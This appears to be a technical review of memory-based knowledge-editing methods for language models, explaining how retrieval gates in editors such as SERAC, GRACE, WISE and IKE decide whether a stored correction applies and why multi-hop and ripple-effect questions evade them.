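# Why retrieval-gated knowledge edits fail on multi-hop and ripple-effect questions

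## Facts, edits and editors that keep corrections outside the model

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a large language model's answers without retraining the model. Such a model is a neural network that predicts text using billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. Its parametric knowledge is what it can answer from those weights alone. This knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as training ends, because heads of government change and companies move their headquarters, and some of it was wrong to begin with. Retraining for every correction would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for other ways to make a model's answers reflect a list of corrections.

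There are two broad ways to correct a model's facts. Weight editing changes some of the model's parameters so that it gives the new fact. A memory-based editor leaves the original weights alone, stores each correction outside them, and checks the store whenever a question arrives. Memory-based editors are easy to maintain and do little harm to the rest of the model, but they are persistently weak on questions that depend on a corrected fact without asking for it directly.

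### Facts and edits

Most of the research works with fact triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, written (s, r, o). An edit is a request to replace the object while the subject and relation stay the same, written (s, r, o → o*). *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a set of test questions for edited models, gives the example (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak).

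They found their real-world edits by comparing two copies of Wikidata, a public database of triples, from April 2021 and April 2023. Liz Truss, who was UK prime minister between Boris Johnson and Rishi Sunak, therefore does not appear in the edit. A year earlier, *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) had illustrated the same idea with an edit that named Johnson as prime minister. The edit naming Sunak is now out of date as well. Andy Burnham took over from Keir Starmer in July 2026, according to Global News' *Andy Burnham sworn in as new U.K. prime minister, replacing Keir Starmer* (2026). Corrections like these go out of date quickly, so anyone who adds one should expect to remove it later.

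Researchers check whether an edit has worked by turning the triple into a question or an unfinished sentence, such as "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", and comparing the model's output with the new object. If an edit reflects a real change in the world, a recently trained model may already give the new answer, so many tests use counterfactual edits, which install a false fact, such as that the engineer James Watt created the film *WALL-E*.

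### Changing the weights

ROME, an early weight editor that many later methods build on, changes the weights in a layer where the fact seems to be stored, so that the prompt about the United Kingdom yields Sunak. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert hundreds or thousands of facts at once. MEND trains a separate network to convert the raw training signal from one corrected example into a weight update. After any of these edits, the model answers at its original speed and needs no extra components.

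The trouble is that a weight does not belong to one fact. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric account of the damage. A model's internal activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. If an edit shifts the activations by an amount c_k along direction k, the size of that shift relative to the normal signal is

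R_k = √n · |c_k| / σ_k

where n is the number of sample inputs and σ_k, a singular value, measures how much the activations for those inputs vary along the direction. Where σ_k is tiny, even a small shift swamps the normal signal, and later edits can add to the distortion. Ren and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that evidence could overturn. Their own evidence is mixed: larger distortion went with worse results for ROME and MEMIT, but showed no clear relation to the results of AlphaEdit, a newer method that restricts its updates to directions meant to spare existing knowledge.

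The damage is easier to establish than its cause. Ren and colleagues tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on five sets of mathematics problems before and after editing it. Its average accuracy was 53.5 per cent before any edit, 50.7 per cent after ten edits with ROME, and zero after a hundred. With AlphaEdit it was still 53.1 per cent after a hundred edits, so collapse, though common among weight editors, is not inevitable.

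### Reasons for keeping edits in a memory

A memory avoids this kind of damage because it leaves the model unchanged. When the editor finds no stored edit relevant to a question, the model answers exactly as it did before. Stored edits also remain effective in large numbers. Ren and colleagues tested a simple retrieval method, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which looks up relevant stored text and places it in the prompt. They applied every edit in ZsRE, a standard dataset of question-and-answer edits, one after another on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the end, SCR produced the new answer for 84 per cent of the edits and AlphaEdit for 69 per cent, while ROME and MEMIT had fallen to zero.

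A stored edit is also easy to remove. SoLA, an editor described in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026), keeps each edit as a small add-on module with a key and loads the module only when a question lies close enough to the key. Asked which constellation contains the star Nu Cancri, the model answered Hydra before the edit, Cancer after it, and Hydra again once the researchers deleted the key. Their demonstration covers only five questions, four with the key deleted and one with it kept. That is a small test, but a larger one is hardly necessary, because a module that never loads cannot affect the answer. An editor that stores its edits as sentences can likewise undo an edit by deleting its sentence.

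Removing one edit from the weights is much harder. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which neither the original model nor the full list of edits is available. Earlier methods remove the strongest components of the edited weight matrix, which removes good edits along with bad ones. On GPT2-XL with edits by ROME, a model treated this way agreed with the edited model on only 21 per cent of the edits that should have stayed. The paper's selective method raised the figure to 74 per cent, but still disturbed about a quarter of those edits.

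The remaining advantage of a memory is that it can work with closed models, whose weights are not public. Mitchell and colleagues designed their editor, SERAC, as a wrapper that needs no access to the base model's parameters, and Zhong and colleagues ran a memory of edits with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo using only prompts. Not every memory-based editor has this advantage. SoLA inserts its modules into a layer of the network and reads the model's internal activations to find the right key, so it needs access to the model's internals even though it never alters the original weights.

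Keeping corrections outside the model has drawbacks. SCR takes longer to answer than the unedited model because it must search the store and then process a longer prompt. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) says external storage makes edits easier to trace, but warns that matching each question to the right edit gets harder as edits accumulate. *ManiEdit* (2026) raises the more basic objection that these methods depend heavily on accurate retrieval, have trouble even with rewordings of an edit, and leave the model dependent on its store wherever it is used.

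### Two decisions for every question

For each question, a memory-based editor must determine which stored edit, if any, applies and how that edit should change the answer. SERAC uses a separate small network for each of these two tasks. One estimates whether the question falls within an edit's scope, meaning the set of questions whose correct answer the edit changes, and the other writes the answer when an edit applies. The part of any such editor that determines whether an edit applies is the gate. Both gates and answering components take many forms. GRACE's gate, for instance, compares the model's internal activations with stored keys. Editors that work by prompting give the retrieved edit to the base model, which writes the answer.

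The gate decides first, so if it leaves the relevant edit in the store, no later step can make up for it. The base model answers from its weights, and the user receives a fluent, outdated answer with no sign that a correction existed. If the gate supplies the edit but the answering component mishandles it, the user may see the same outdated answer, so a wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which decision failed.

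### A paraphrase and a dependent question

Suppose the memory holds an edit that changes the British prime minister from Johnson to Sunak. The question "Who leads the British government?" is a paraphrase of the edited triple, so the answer, Rishi Sunak, is in the edit itself.

Answering "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" also requires the edit, but the edit doesn't contain the answer. Before the edit, the answer follows from two triples, (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) and (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson). After the edit, it follows from (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak) and (Rishi Sunak, spouse, Akshata Murty). The edit supplies only the first triple of the new pair. The second was already true and has to come from the model's parametric knowledge or some other source of facts.

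This is a multi-hop question, one that takes a chain of facts to answer. Zhong and colleagues write the chain as ⟨(s₁, r₁, o₁), …, (sₙ, rₙ, oₙ)⟩, where oᵢ = sᵢ₊₁, meaning each fact's object is the next fact's subject. The question mentions s₁ and the relations, and asks for oₙ. Each triple is a hop, so the question about the Prime Minister's spouse has two. Answering it requires getting from the United Kingdom to Rishi Sunak, and from him to his wife. Sunak is the bridge entity, and the question doesn't name him.

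Longer chains can involve several edits. One MQuAKE test case asks for the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered. In reality the chain runs from *WALL-E* to Andrew Stanton, to Pixar, to Emeryville. One counterfactual edit makes James Watt the film's creator, and another moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. With both edits, the chain runs from *WALL-E* to James Watt, to the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The edit about the university matters only because the edit about the film sends the chain through Glasgow. An editor that uses only the question's wording can miss this connection, because the question mentions *WALL-E* and its creator but not Watt or any university.

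An edit's ripple effects are the other facts that must be changed, added or dropped because of it. When an edit replaces Johnson with Sunak as Prime Minister, the Prime Minister's spouse changes from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty. The statement that Sunak heads the British government becomes true, and the same statement about Johnson becomes false. Many other facts, such as Johnson's marriage, stay the same. An editor that replaced Carrie Johnson with Akshata Murty everywhere would make a different mistake by changing facts that the edit doesn't affect.

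### The four usual scores

Researchers commonly grade an editor on four scores, each an average over a set of test questions. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the formulas.

- Success on the edit, or reliability, is the share of edits for which the edited model gives the new object when asked directly.
- Success on paraphrases, or generalization, is the share of reworded versions of the edit question that receive the new object.
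- Locality is the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model gives the same answer as the unedited one.
- Portability is the share of questions about dependent facts that receive the answer the edit implies.

Locality and portability scores need care when compared across papers. Some researchers, including Ren and colleagues, report locality as the share of unrelated questions answered correctly, which means little without the score from before the edit. SCR's locality on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was only 16 per cent, but the unedited model scored 14. Portability covers more than multi-hop questions. Yao and colleagues divide it into questions that call the subject by another name, questions that reverse the relation, and what they call one-hop questions, which go one step beyond the edit. Their one-hop example changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College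 to the University of Michigan, then asks which city he lived in as a student, which is two hops by the usual count.

Yao and colleagues tested SERAC and IKE, an editor that always places the edited fact in the prompt, on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The edits come from ZsRE, and the results below are percentages.

| Score | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the edit | 90.2 | 100.0 |
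| Success on paraphrases | 90.0 | 99.9 |
| Locality | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Portability: subject under another name | 17.8 | 88.8 |
| Portability: reversed relation | 1.3 | 93.0 |
| Portability: one step beyond the edit | 5.5 | 55.4 |

On CounterFact, another standard dataset, SERAC scored about 99 per cent or better on the edits, their paraphrases and unrelated questions. But it correctly answered only about one in eighteen questions that lie a single step beyond an edit. This is unlikely to be because GPT-J lacked the linking facts, since Yao and colleagues discarded test cases in which the model could not supply the linked fact by itself.

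IKE's results suggest that much of the loss occurs when the edit fails to reach the component that answers. The comparison with SERAC is imperfect, though, because IKE lets GPT-J write the answer, whereas SERAC passes the question to a separate, smaller model whenever its gate opens, and that model may lack the linking fact. Yao and colleagues attribute SERAC's failures to both its gate and its answering model, but the portability score cannot show how much each contributes. IKE's wider reach also comes with a locality of only 59 per cent, since a fact that is always in the prompt can affect answers to unrelated questions.

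A model can get dependent questions wrong even when the edit is supplied in its context. *Cortex* (2026) includes a reference run in which Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a newer and larger model, received the new facts as context. It scored 99.7 per cent on the edits and 97.7 per cent on paraphrases, but 66.9 per cent on portability, which means it got about a third of the dependent questions wrong.

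## How a gate decides whether an edit applies

Most gates convert the question into a form they can compare with the stored edits, score each edit by how well it matches, and accept the best match only if its score passes a threshold. A strict threshold leads to missed edits, where the gate doesn't supply an edit the answer needs, while a loose one leads to false fires, where the editor applies an edit to a question it doesn't affect. A threshold can avoid both errors only if every question that needs an edit scores higher than every question that doesn't, so the gate's accuracy depends heavily on what it compares.

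### SERAC: a classifier trained on pairs

SERAC stores each edit as text, usually a question with its new answer. Its gate, a classifier g, takes a stored edit z and a question x and outputs the probability that x falls within the scope of z. For each new question, SERAC computes this probability for every edit in the store and keeps the edit with the highest one, z*. The rule from there is short:

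- If g(z*, x) is below 0.5, the base model answers the question as if there were no edits.
- If g(z*, x) is 0.5 or more, SERAC's answering network, the counterfactual model, works from the question and z* together.

Only one edit ever gets through. Mitchell and colleagues chose this limit to reduce interference between edits.

They built the classifier in two versions. The cheaper one converts the edit and the question separately into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and derives the probability from the distance between them:

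log g(z, x) = −‖e(z) − e(x)‖²

Here e(z) and e(x) are the two embeddings. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a squared distance of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the gate opens for any question whose embedding lies within a sphere of fixed size around an edit. The other version, cross-attention, runs the edit and the question through the network together, so it can compare them word by word. This helps when small details matter, as in Mitchell and colleagues' example of two sentences that differ only in whether the United States had recorded 105,000 or 111,000 coronavirus deaths. A single embedding may not capture that difference.

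Cross-attention takes longer than comparing embeddings. In a fact-checking task with ten stored edits, it raised the time per answer from 7 to 19 milliseconds, whereas the embedding version added 5 milliseconds to an 87-millisecond answer in question answering. But on QA-hard, a set of difficult questions that Mitchell and colleagues built to test scope, switching from embeddings to cross-attention raised SERAC's success on in-scope questions from 92.1 to 98.3 per cent.

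To train the classifier, they pair each edit with a question inside its scope, x_in, and one outside it, x_out, and minimize

ℓ = −E[log g(z, x_in) + log(1 − g(z, x_out))]

where E is the average over the training edits. Giving an in-scope question a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while giving it 0.1 adds about 2.3. The counterfactual model trains separately, and only on in-scope questions paired with the right edit.

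The classifier therefore learns its notion of scope from the pairs. In the basic question-answering task, the in-scope questions are rewordings of the edit and the out-of-scope questions are random. QA-hard adds harder questions of both kinds. Programs generate the additional in-scope questions from each edit. For example, an edit naming Boris Johnson as prime minister yields "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and "True or False: Theresa May is the UK PM". The harder out-of-scope questions resemble the edit but don't depend on it, such as a question about USS Sumner's vessel type for an edit about USS Lawrence's. Mitchell and colleagues chose these by ranking candidates by their similarity to the edit, discarding the nearest 50 because some might be rewordings, and sampling from the next 50.

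"Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale" describes the generated in-scope questions as logically entailed by the edit, but these questions depend only on the edited fact. Anyone who knows that Boris Johnson is the British prime minister can answer both examples. The question about the prime minister's spouse requires a second fact. The methods used to build QA-hard do not produce such questions because they work only from the edit's question and answer.

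Even on these questions, the gate was the weaker part of the system. Mitchell and colleagues measured the two components separately on QA-hard, with these results in percentages:

| Questions | Gate's accuracy | Counterfactual model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| In scope, hard | 85.5 | 98.7 |
| Out of scope, easy | 99.6 | 12.3 |
| Out of scope, hard | 96.7 | 4.2 |

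The gate misclassified about one in seven of the hard in-scope questions, roughly eleven times the error rate of the counterfactual model. The low figures in the last column matter only when the gate opens by mistake, in which case the answer is nearly always wrong. Such mistakes were common in the fact-checking task, where the gate classified only 70.6 per cent of the hard out-of-scope claims correctly.

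### GRACE: stored activations with a radius

A gate can also use the base model's own activations instead of a trained classifier. One simple method that Mitchell and colleagues compared with SERAC stores the average activation for each edited question and returns the stored answer whenever a new question's activation lies within a fixed distance of the stored one. It succeeded on 94.4 per cent of in-scope questions in the basic task but only 51.5 per cent in QA-hard.

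*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, which attaches a table to one layer of the model. Each entry in the table has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that entered the layer when the model processed the edited question. The value is a vector that makes the model produce the corrected answer when it replaces the layer's output; GRACE finds it by 100 steps of gradient descent. The radius is how far from the key a question's activation can be and still count as a match.

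For a new question, GRACE finds the nearest key by straight-line distance. If the question lies within the key's radius, that key's value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer computes its normal output and the original model answers. In models that generate text, the replacement happens only at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt.

The radii change as edits arrive. GRACE counts a new edit as near an existing key if the distance between them is no more than the key's radius plus the default radius for new entries. There are three cases:

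- If the edit is near no key, GRACE adds an entry with the default radius.
- If it is near a key with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius to take in the new question and adds no entry.
- If it is near a key with a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

Enlarging a radius saves space. Hartvigsen and colleagues needed only 137 keys for 1,000 ZsRE edits to T5, a small question-answering model. But enlarging a radius also groups edits by their answers, so one key can cover facts about different subjects.

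A worse side effect of splitting is that a key can stop matching paraphrases it used to match. Suppose a key has a radius of 3 and a new edit with a different answer arrives at a distance of 2. Both radii become 1, so the first key no longer matches a paraphrase at a distance of 1.5. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tracked the radii over 15 successive edits to LLaMA-2-7B and found that they shrank exponentially. Starting with a larger radius did not help. With starting radii from 1 to 500, GRACE left unrelated questions alone but missed most paraphrases.

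Shrinking radii are probably not the whole explanation. No split can have occurred after a single edit, yet GRACE gave the new answer to only 36 per cent of ZsRE paraphrases on LLaMA-2-7B, which is also the unedited model's accuracy on that dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that the last token's activation in a text-generating model poorly reflects what a question means. If so, two wordings of the same question can have activations that are far apart, and a radius wide enough to cover both will also cover unrelated questions.

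BalancEdit, a later editor for models that handle both images and text, sets each edit's radius to a weighted sum of its distance from a rewording, which should match, and its distance from a blank black image, which should not. Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, rated it the most balanced of four editors on medical images. They also found that GRACE and BalancEdit were very sensitive to the settings that control the radius, and that the best values differed widely between models. They attribute this to the fact that medical models' activations lie in a narrow cone, whose width varies from model to model.

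### WISE: routing between two sets of weights

WISE does not compare the question with any individual edit. It copies part of one layer's weights, W, and trains the edits into the copy, W′, which Wang and colleagues call the side memory. The original weights, or main memory, stay as they were. For each question, the gate measures how much difference the edits make to the layer's output:

Δ(x) = ‖a(x) · (W′ − W)‖₂

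where a(x) is the activation that the weights multiply. If Δ(x) exceeds a threshold, the layer uses the side memory, and otherwise it uses the main memory.

WISE has to train this difference to be large for edited questions and small for others. An extra term in the loss pushes Δ below 5 for unrelated text and above 20 for edited questions, and keeps the two at least 10 apart. The threshold is the smallest Δ that any edited question has produced so far. New edits can lower the threshold but never raise it, so one edit whose question produces a small Δ loosens the gate for every question.

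The extra term protects unrelated answers but makes edits less successful. After 1,000 ZsRE edits on LLaMA-2-7B, WISE left every unrelated answer unchanged with the term and 72 per cent of them unchanged without it. But the term lowered success on the edits from 84 to 77 per cent and success on paraphrases from 79 to 72 per cent. Even with the term, WISE did far better on paraphrases than GRACE, which succeeded on 8 per cent of them after the same number of edits.

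When WISE's gate opens, the question passes through weights that merge all the edits. A variant for longer streams of edits, WISE-Retrieve, keeps several side memories and chooses the one with the largest Δ. After 3,000 edits, it chose the right one only about 60 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the edits were too similar because they all came from one dataset. When they trained each side memory to keep Δ low on samples of earlier edits, accuracy rose to nearly 88 per cent.

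*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) reports an independent test of WISE on 147 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. The editing software's own check reported that 141 edits had succeeded, but when the model generated its answers freely, only two-thirds were correct. Singh attributes the gap to the routing step, though the comparison does not separate routing from other differences between the two scoring methods.

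*MEMOIR* (2025) makes the same idea more fine-grained. It adds a layer of memory weights in which each edit changes only some of the columns, and each question activates its own set of columns. The overlap between the two sets acts as the gate, without a separate search for the nearest edit.

### IKE: leaving the decision to the model

Because IKE's prompt always contains the edit, the base model has to judge whether it applies. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, teach the model to make this judgement with 32 worked examples placed ahead of the question. Each example states a new fact, then gives a prompt and its correct completion. There are three types:

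- Copy examples repeat the new fact's own prompt and complete it with the new object.
- Update examples reword the prompt and again use the new object.
- Retain examples use a prompt that the new fact does not affect, and keep the original answer. After a new fact about the American president, for instance, a prompt about the president of Russia keeps its usual completion.

IKE uses a similarity search only to choose the examples. It searches a training set for facts that resemble the edit, without using the user's question.

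Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-J on CounterFact, removing one component at a time. In the results below, the paraphrase score is the percentage of reworded prompts for which the model assigns a higher probability to the new object than to the original. The neighbour score is the percentage of prompts about similar, unedited facts for which the original object remains more probable.

| Examples in the prompt | Paraphrase score | Neighbour score |
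|---|---|---|
| All three types | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| No copy examples | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| No update examples | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| No retain examples | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| All three types, chosen at random | 95.8 | 45.0 |
| None, only the edit | 91.0 | 37.9 |

Gating depends mostly on the retain examples. Without them, the model did worse on neighbouring facts than with no examples at all, presumably because the answer in every remaining example is the new object. Gating also improves with model size. OPT, with 175 billion parameters, scored 98.8 on paraphrases and 85.1 on neighbours.

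Choosing the examples requires balancing the success of the edit against the preservation of unrelated facts. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a retriever to pick the mix and order of examples for each edit. When the training signal rewarded only the success of the edit, the retriever discarded every retain example, the type meant to preserve unrelated facts.

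Zheng and colleagues tested one edit at a time. They note that a prompt can't hold very many edits, and propose adding a memory from which to retrieve the right one. This puts a gate back before the prompt, so the result depends on both the gate and the model. Mitchell and colleagues had tried such a combination in 2022, in which SERAC's classifier chose the edit and the base model, T5-large, answered from it. On QA-hard, this combination succeeded on 27.8 per cent of in-scope questions, against 91.3 per cent for the full SERAC. Both used the same gate, so the difference came from the answering component.

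### Checking the best match

A similarity search always returns the nearest stored edit, even if nothing in the store is relevant. *LadderEdit* (2026) treats selection as a problem separate from storage: an editor that selects the right edit can recover its full effect, but selection can fail when a question is close to an edit without matching it exactly. Several recent editors therefore test whatever the search returns before applying it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), for example, retrieves the most relevant edit for an image and a question, then decides separately whether to use it.

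A gate can use a different threshold for each question instead of one fixed number. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning* (2024) trains an additional embedding, the Knowledge Sentinel, alongside the network that encodes edits and questions. The editor uses the sentinel to calculate each question's threshold.

INLAY, the editor that Singh built, combines three checks. It stores each edit as a row containing an embedding of the fact in question form and the tokens of the new answer. The embedding comes from a separate sentence encoder trained to place paraphrases close together, so INLAY does not depend on the base model's activations as GRACE does. To open the gate, the best match has to pass these tests:

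- Its similarity to the question must exceed a threshold.
- It must beat the runner-up by a set margin.
- The question must concern the stored relation as well as the stored subject. A question about the capital of the United Kingdom should fail this test against an edit about its head of government.

If the match passes, INLAY raises the score of each token in the stored answer in turn, so the model outputs exactly that answer. If the match fails, the output is identical to the unedited model's. Because INLAY can only output the stored answer, there is a limit to how wide its gate should be. Opening the gate for the question about the prime minister's spouse would produce the wrong answer, "Rishi Sunak".

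Some evidence supports the margin test. With 400 edits in memory on GPT-2-XL, raising the required margin from 0 to 0.15 increased locality from 57 to 100 per cent. In related experiments, Singh scored retrieved edits with a cross-encoder, a network that processes the question and the edit together. Raising its confidence cut-off from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because even wrong edits scored above 0.97. A high score is weak evidence that an edit applies if several unrelated edits score just as high. Singh then trained a small predictor on the pattern of scores across all the candidates, including the gap between the best and the next best. On a dataset held out of training, it ranked a reliable retrieval above an unreliable one about 96 per cent of the time.

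INLAY's published results, however, provide little evidence about the full set of checks. In the main CounterFact and ZsRE tests, the memory held one edit at a time, so there was no runner-up to beat. A later code audit found that the answer-generation code had skipped the margin and relation tests. Singh fixed the fault and reran one of the affected comparisons, and the scores changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

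### Returning more than one edit

The question about *WALL-E* in the previous section depends on two edits. A gate that returns at most one edit cannot supply both in a single pass, however accurate it is. INLAY's margin test could make this worse, because two relevant edits with similar scores would look like an ambiguous match.

The simplest change is to retrieve a fixed number of edits. SCR does this, then runs a confirmation step on the retrieved facts. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) tested it with one, three, five and ten facts. On Llama-2, five gave the best overall results for a set of counterfactual Wikidata edits, though locality fell considerably. One worked best for ZsRE on Llama-2, and three worked best for ZsRE on Llama-3.1. No single setting suited every model and dataset, which is unsurprising when some questions need one edit and others need none.

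*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) lets the number of edits vary with the question. A search first returns a set of candidate edits. A cross-encoder then takes each candidate as a premise and the question as a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment if the edit is relevant. The method keeps every edit with that label, and if there are none, the unedited model answers. The cross-encoder learns relevance from labelled pairs, as SERAC's classifier does, so whether it accepts an edit that bears only indirectly on the question will depend heavily on how those pairs label such cases.

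Another way to supply several edits is to store them together. The router in *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) returns one memory record or none. Different versions of the router look for the edited subject's name in the question, compare embeddings, or use a small network that receives the words of the question and the edit without their order. For multi-hop tests from MQuAKE, each record contains all the edits for one test case, so a single match supplies them all. This is possible because the test's designers know which edits belong together. An ordinary store of corrections would not contain that information.

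The table lists what each gate compares and how much it can return for one question.

| Editor | What the gate compares | What it can return |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | The question's text with the text of each edit | One edit or none |
| GRACE | The question's activation at one layer with stored activations | One stored value or none |
| WISE | The edits' effect on one layer's output with a threshold | A whole side memory or none |
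| MEMOIR | The columns a question activates with those the edits changed | Whatever the shared columns hold |
| IKE | Nothing before the prompt; the model judges from examples | The edit, every time |
| INLAY | The question's embedding with stored embeddings, plus margin and relation | One edit or none |
| SCR | The question with stored statements, plus a confirmation step | Several edits; tests retrieved up to ten |
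| Entailment selector | Each retrieved edit together with the question | Any number of the retrieved edits, or none |
| Record router | The subject's name, the words or the embeddings | One record or none; a record can hold several edits |

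## Why questions that depend on an edit indirectly get past the gate

Most gates compare the question with the stored edits once, before the model has worked out any part of the answer. This usually works for a paraphrase, but not for a question that depends on an edit through other facts. MQuAKE's *WALL-E* case shows where the comparison fails.

### The WALL-E question step by step

The MQuAKE templates (Zhong et al.) turn the two edits in this case into the sentences "WALL-E was created by James Watt" and "The headquarters of University of Glasgow is located in the city of Beijing". The question is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?", and the correct answer after both edits is Beijing.

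The question and the first sentence both mention the film and its creation. But the question also mentions an employer and a headquarters, which the first sentence does not, and it asks for a city, while the first sentence gives a person. A lenient gate might accept this match and a strict one might reject it. The question shares even less with the second sentence, only the words "headquarters", "city" and "located". It would share the same words with an edit about the headquarters of Toyota or the Red Cross, so nothing in its wording points to Glasgow in particular.

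The table below lists the answer for each set of edits the gate could supply, assuming the model knows all the unedited facts and reasons correctly from whatever it receives.

| Edits supplied | Chain of facts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | *WALL-E* → Andrew Stanton → Pixar → Emeryville | Emeryville |
| Creator only | *WALL-E* → James Watt → University of Glasgow → Glasgow | Glasgow |
| Headquarters only | *WALL-E* → Andrew Stanton → Pixar → Emeryville | Emeryville |
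| Both | *WALL-E* → James Watt → University of Glasgow → Beijing | Beijing |

The headquarters edit changes nothing on its own, so a gate that considers each edit separately has good reason to reject it.

If the headquarters edit did match, editors that output a stored answer, such as GRACE and INLAY, would return "Beijing", which is correct only because the edited fact is the last in the chain. A gate loose enough to make that match would probably also match questions about many other headquarters, and the editor would return "Beijing" for those too.

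### The question leaves out the bridge entities

The question deliberately names neither James Watt nor the University of Glasgow. Zhong and colleagues had ChatGPT write the questions from chains in which variables replaced the bridge entities. For one chain about a comic book, they gave ChatGPT the title and told it only that the book's author was x1, a citizen of x2, and that x2 was on continent x3. They also told it to name only the first entity in the chain.

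Rewording the question doesn't help. Each MQuAKE case has three versions of its question, and all three in this case name only *WALL-E*. Training an encoder to place paraphrases close together would bring these versions closer to one another, but nothing in that training would move them toward an edit about Glasgow.

MQuAKE may exaggerate this difficulty, because people writing their own questions might name a bridge entity more often. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that human-written questions would be closer to real use. Still, people often describe someone because they don't know the name. A person who asks who is married to the British Prime Minister may not know who the Prime Minister is, or may be thinking of the previous one.

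Longer questions also have less in common with an edit, whether or not they depend on it. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of about 311,000 edits from Wikidata, each with one question that depends on the edit and one that doesn't. Most editors did worse on dependent questions that combined several complications, such as an extra hop and an alias. Adding hops to the unaffected questions did not make them harder, and sometimes made them easier. Chen and colleagues suggest that both results occur because a complex sentence overlaps less with the edit. Only two of the seven editors they tested, SERAC and GRACE, have gates, so the results support this explanation but don't isolate the gate's effect.

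### One edit where several are needed

A gate that returns only its best match can't handle questions that need several edits. These are common in MQuAKE's counterfactual dataset, where 5,463 of the 9,218 cases (59 per cent) involve two to four edits. In its dataset of real changes, every case has exactly one edit. All of those edits concern people taking up positions, and Zhong and colleagues found that combining two of them in a question made little sense. How much the one-edit limit matters in practice therefore depends on what kind of facts an editor has to correct.

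Returning more edits removes the limit, but the right ones still have to rank near the top. In the *WALL-E* case, the film's title helps the creator edit rank highly, but the Glasgow edit competes with every other edit about a headquarters. If the memory holds two hundred of these, the Glasgow edit is unlikely to be among the top five.

### The comparison omits the facts that link them

The fact that James Watt worked for the University of Glasgow connects the two edits. It is a background fact, meaning an unedited fact that stays fixed when we work out what an edit implies. It appears in neither the question nor the edits.

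Imagine that Watt had worked for the University of Edinburgh instead. With the same question and the same two edits, the correct answer would be Edinburgh, and the Glasgow edit would be irrelevant. Whether an edit z is needed for a question x therefore depends on four things:

need(z, x, Z, K)

where Z is the set of other edits in the memory and K is the set of background facts. SERAC's gate computes only g(z, x). Its inputs are identical whether Watt worked in Glasgow or Edinburgh, so its score is too, and it must be wrong in one of the two situations.

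A gate may still work in the actual world, where Watt's employer is settled, because many gates use language models that may have learned about Watt in training. But users can add or delete the other edits in the memory at any time.

The same difficulty arises when a system searches its memory as new information arrives rather than when a question is asked. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (2024) introduced ERASE, which responds to a new document by looking for stored facts that need to change. In multi-hop tests, its retriever often missed some of the facts further down the chain, and the language models also sometimes failed to make necessary edits. The paper distinguishes finding facts that new information affects from finding facts that are merely relevant to it, which is what similarity search is designed to do.

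### Lowering the threshold

If the long *WALL-E* question about an employer's headquarters scores too low against the creator edit, lowering the threshold enough to admit it will probably also admit questions that don't need the edit. "When did *WALL-E* come out?" names the edited subject in a short sentence, so its embedding may well be closer to the edit than the long question's. If so, every threshold that admits the headquarters question also admits the release-date question, which the edit doesn't affect.

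Questions that depend on an edit can look much like questions that don't, as two examples from UniEdit show. One edit gives Nevada as the place where the Alkali meteorite was found. A question about the lowest temperature recorded in the place where the meteorite was found depends on that edit. Another edit gives the diameter of the Helen Sawyer Hogg Telescope. A question about the asteroid discovered at the astronomical complex that includes the telescope doesn't depend on that diameter. Both questions name the edited subject and take more than one hop, so to tell them apart, a gate has to recognize that only the first uses the edited relation.

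GRACE and SERAC are at opposite ends of this trade-off in tests by Chen and colleagues. On Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE kept almost every unaffected answer (99.97 per cent locality), but it scored 51.9 on dependent questions, practically the same as the unedited model's 51.8. SERAC scored 83.7 on dependent questions, but its locality fell to 84.3 per cent. SERAC's high score doesn't show that it handles long chains, because the dependent questions include paraphrases and aliases as well as multi-hop questions, and the scoring was generous, counting a token as correct if it was among the model's five most likely predictions.

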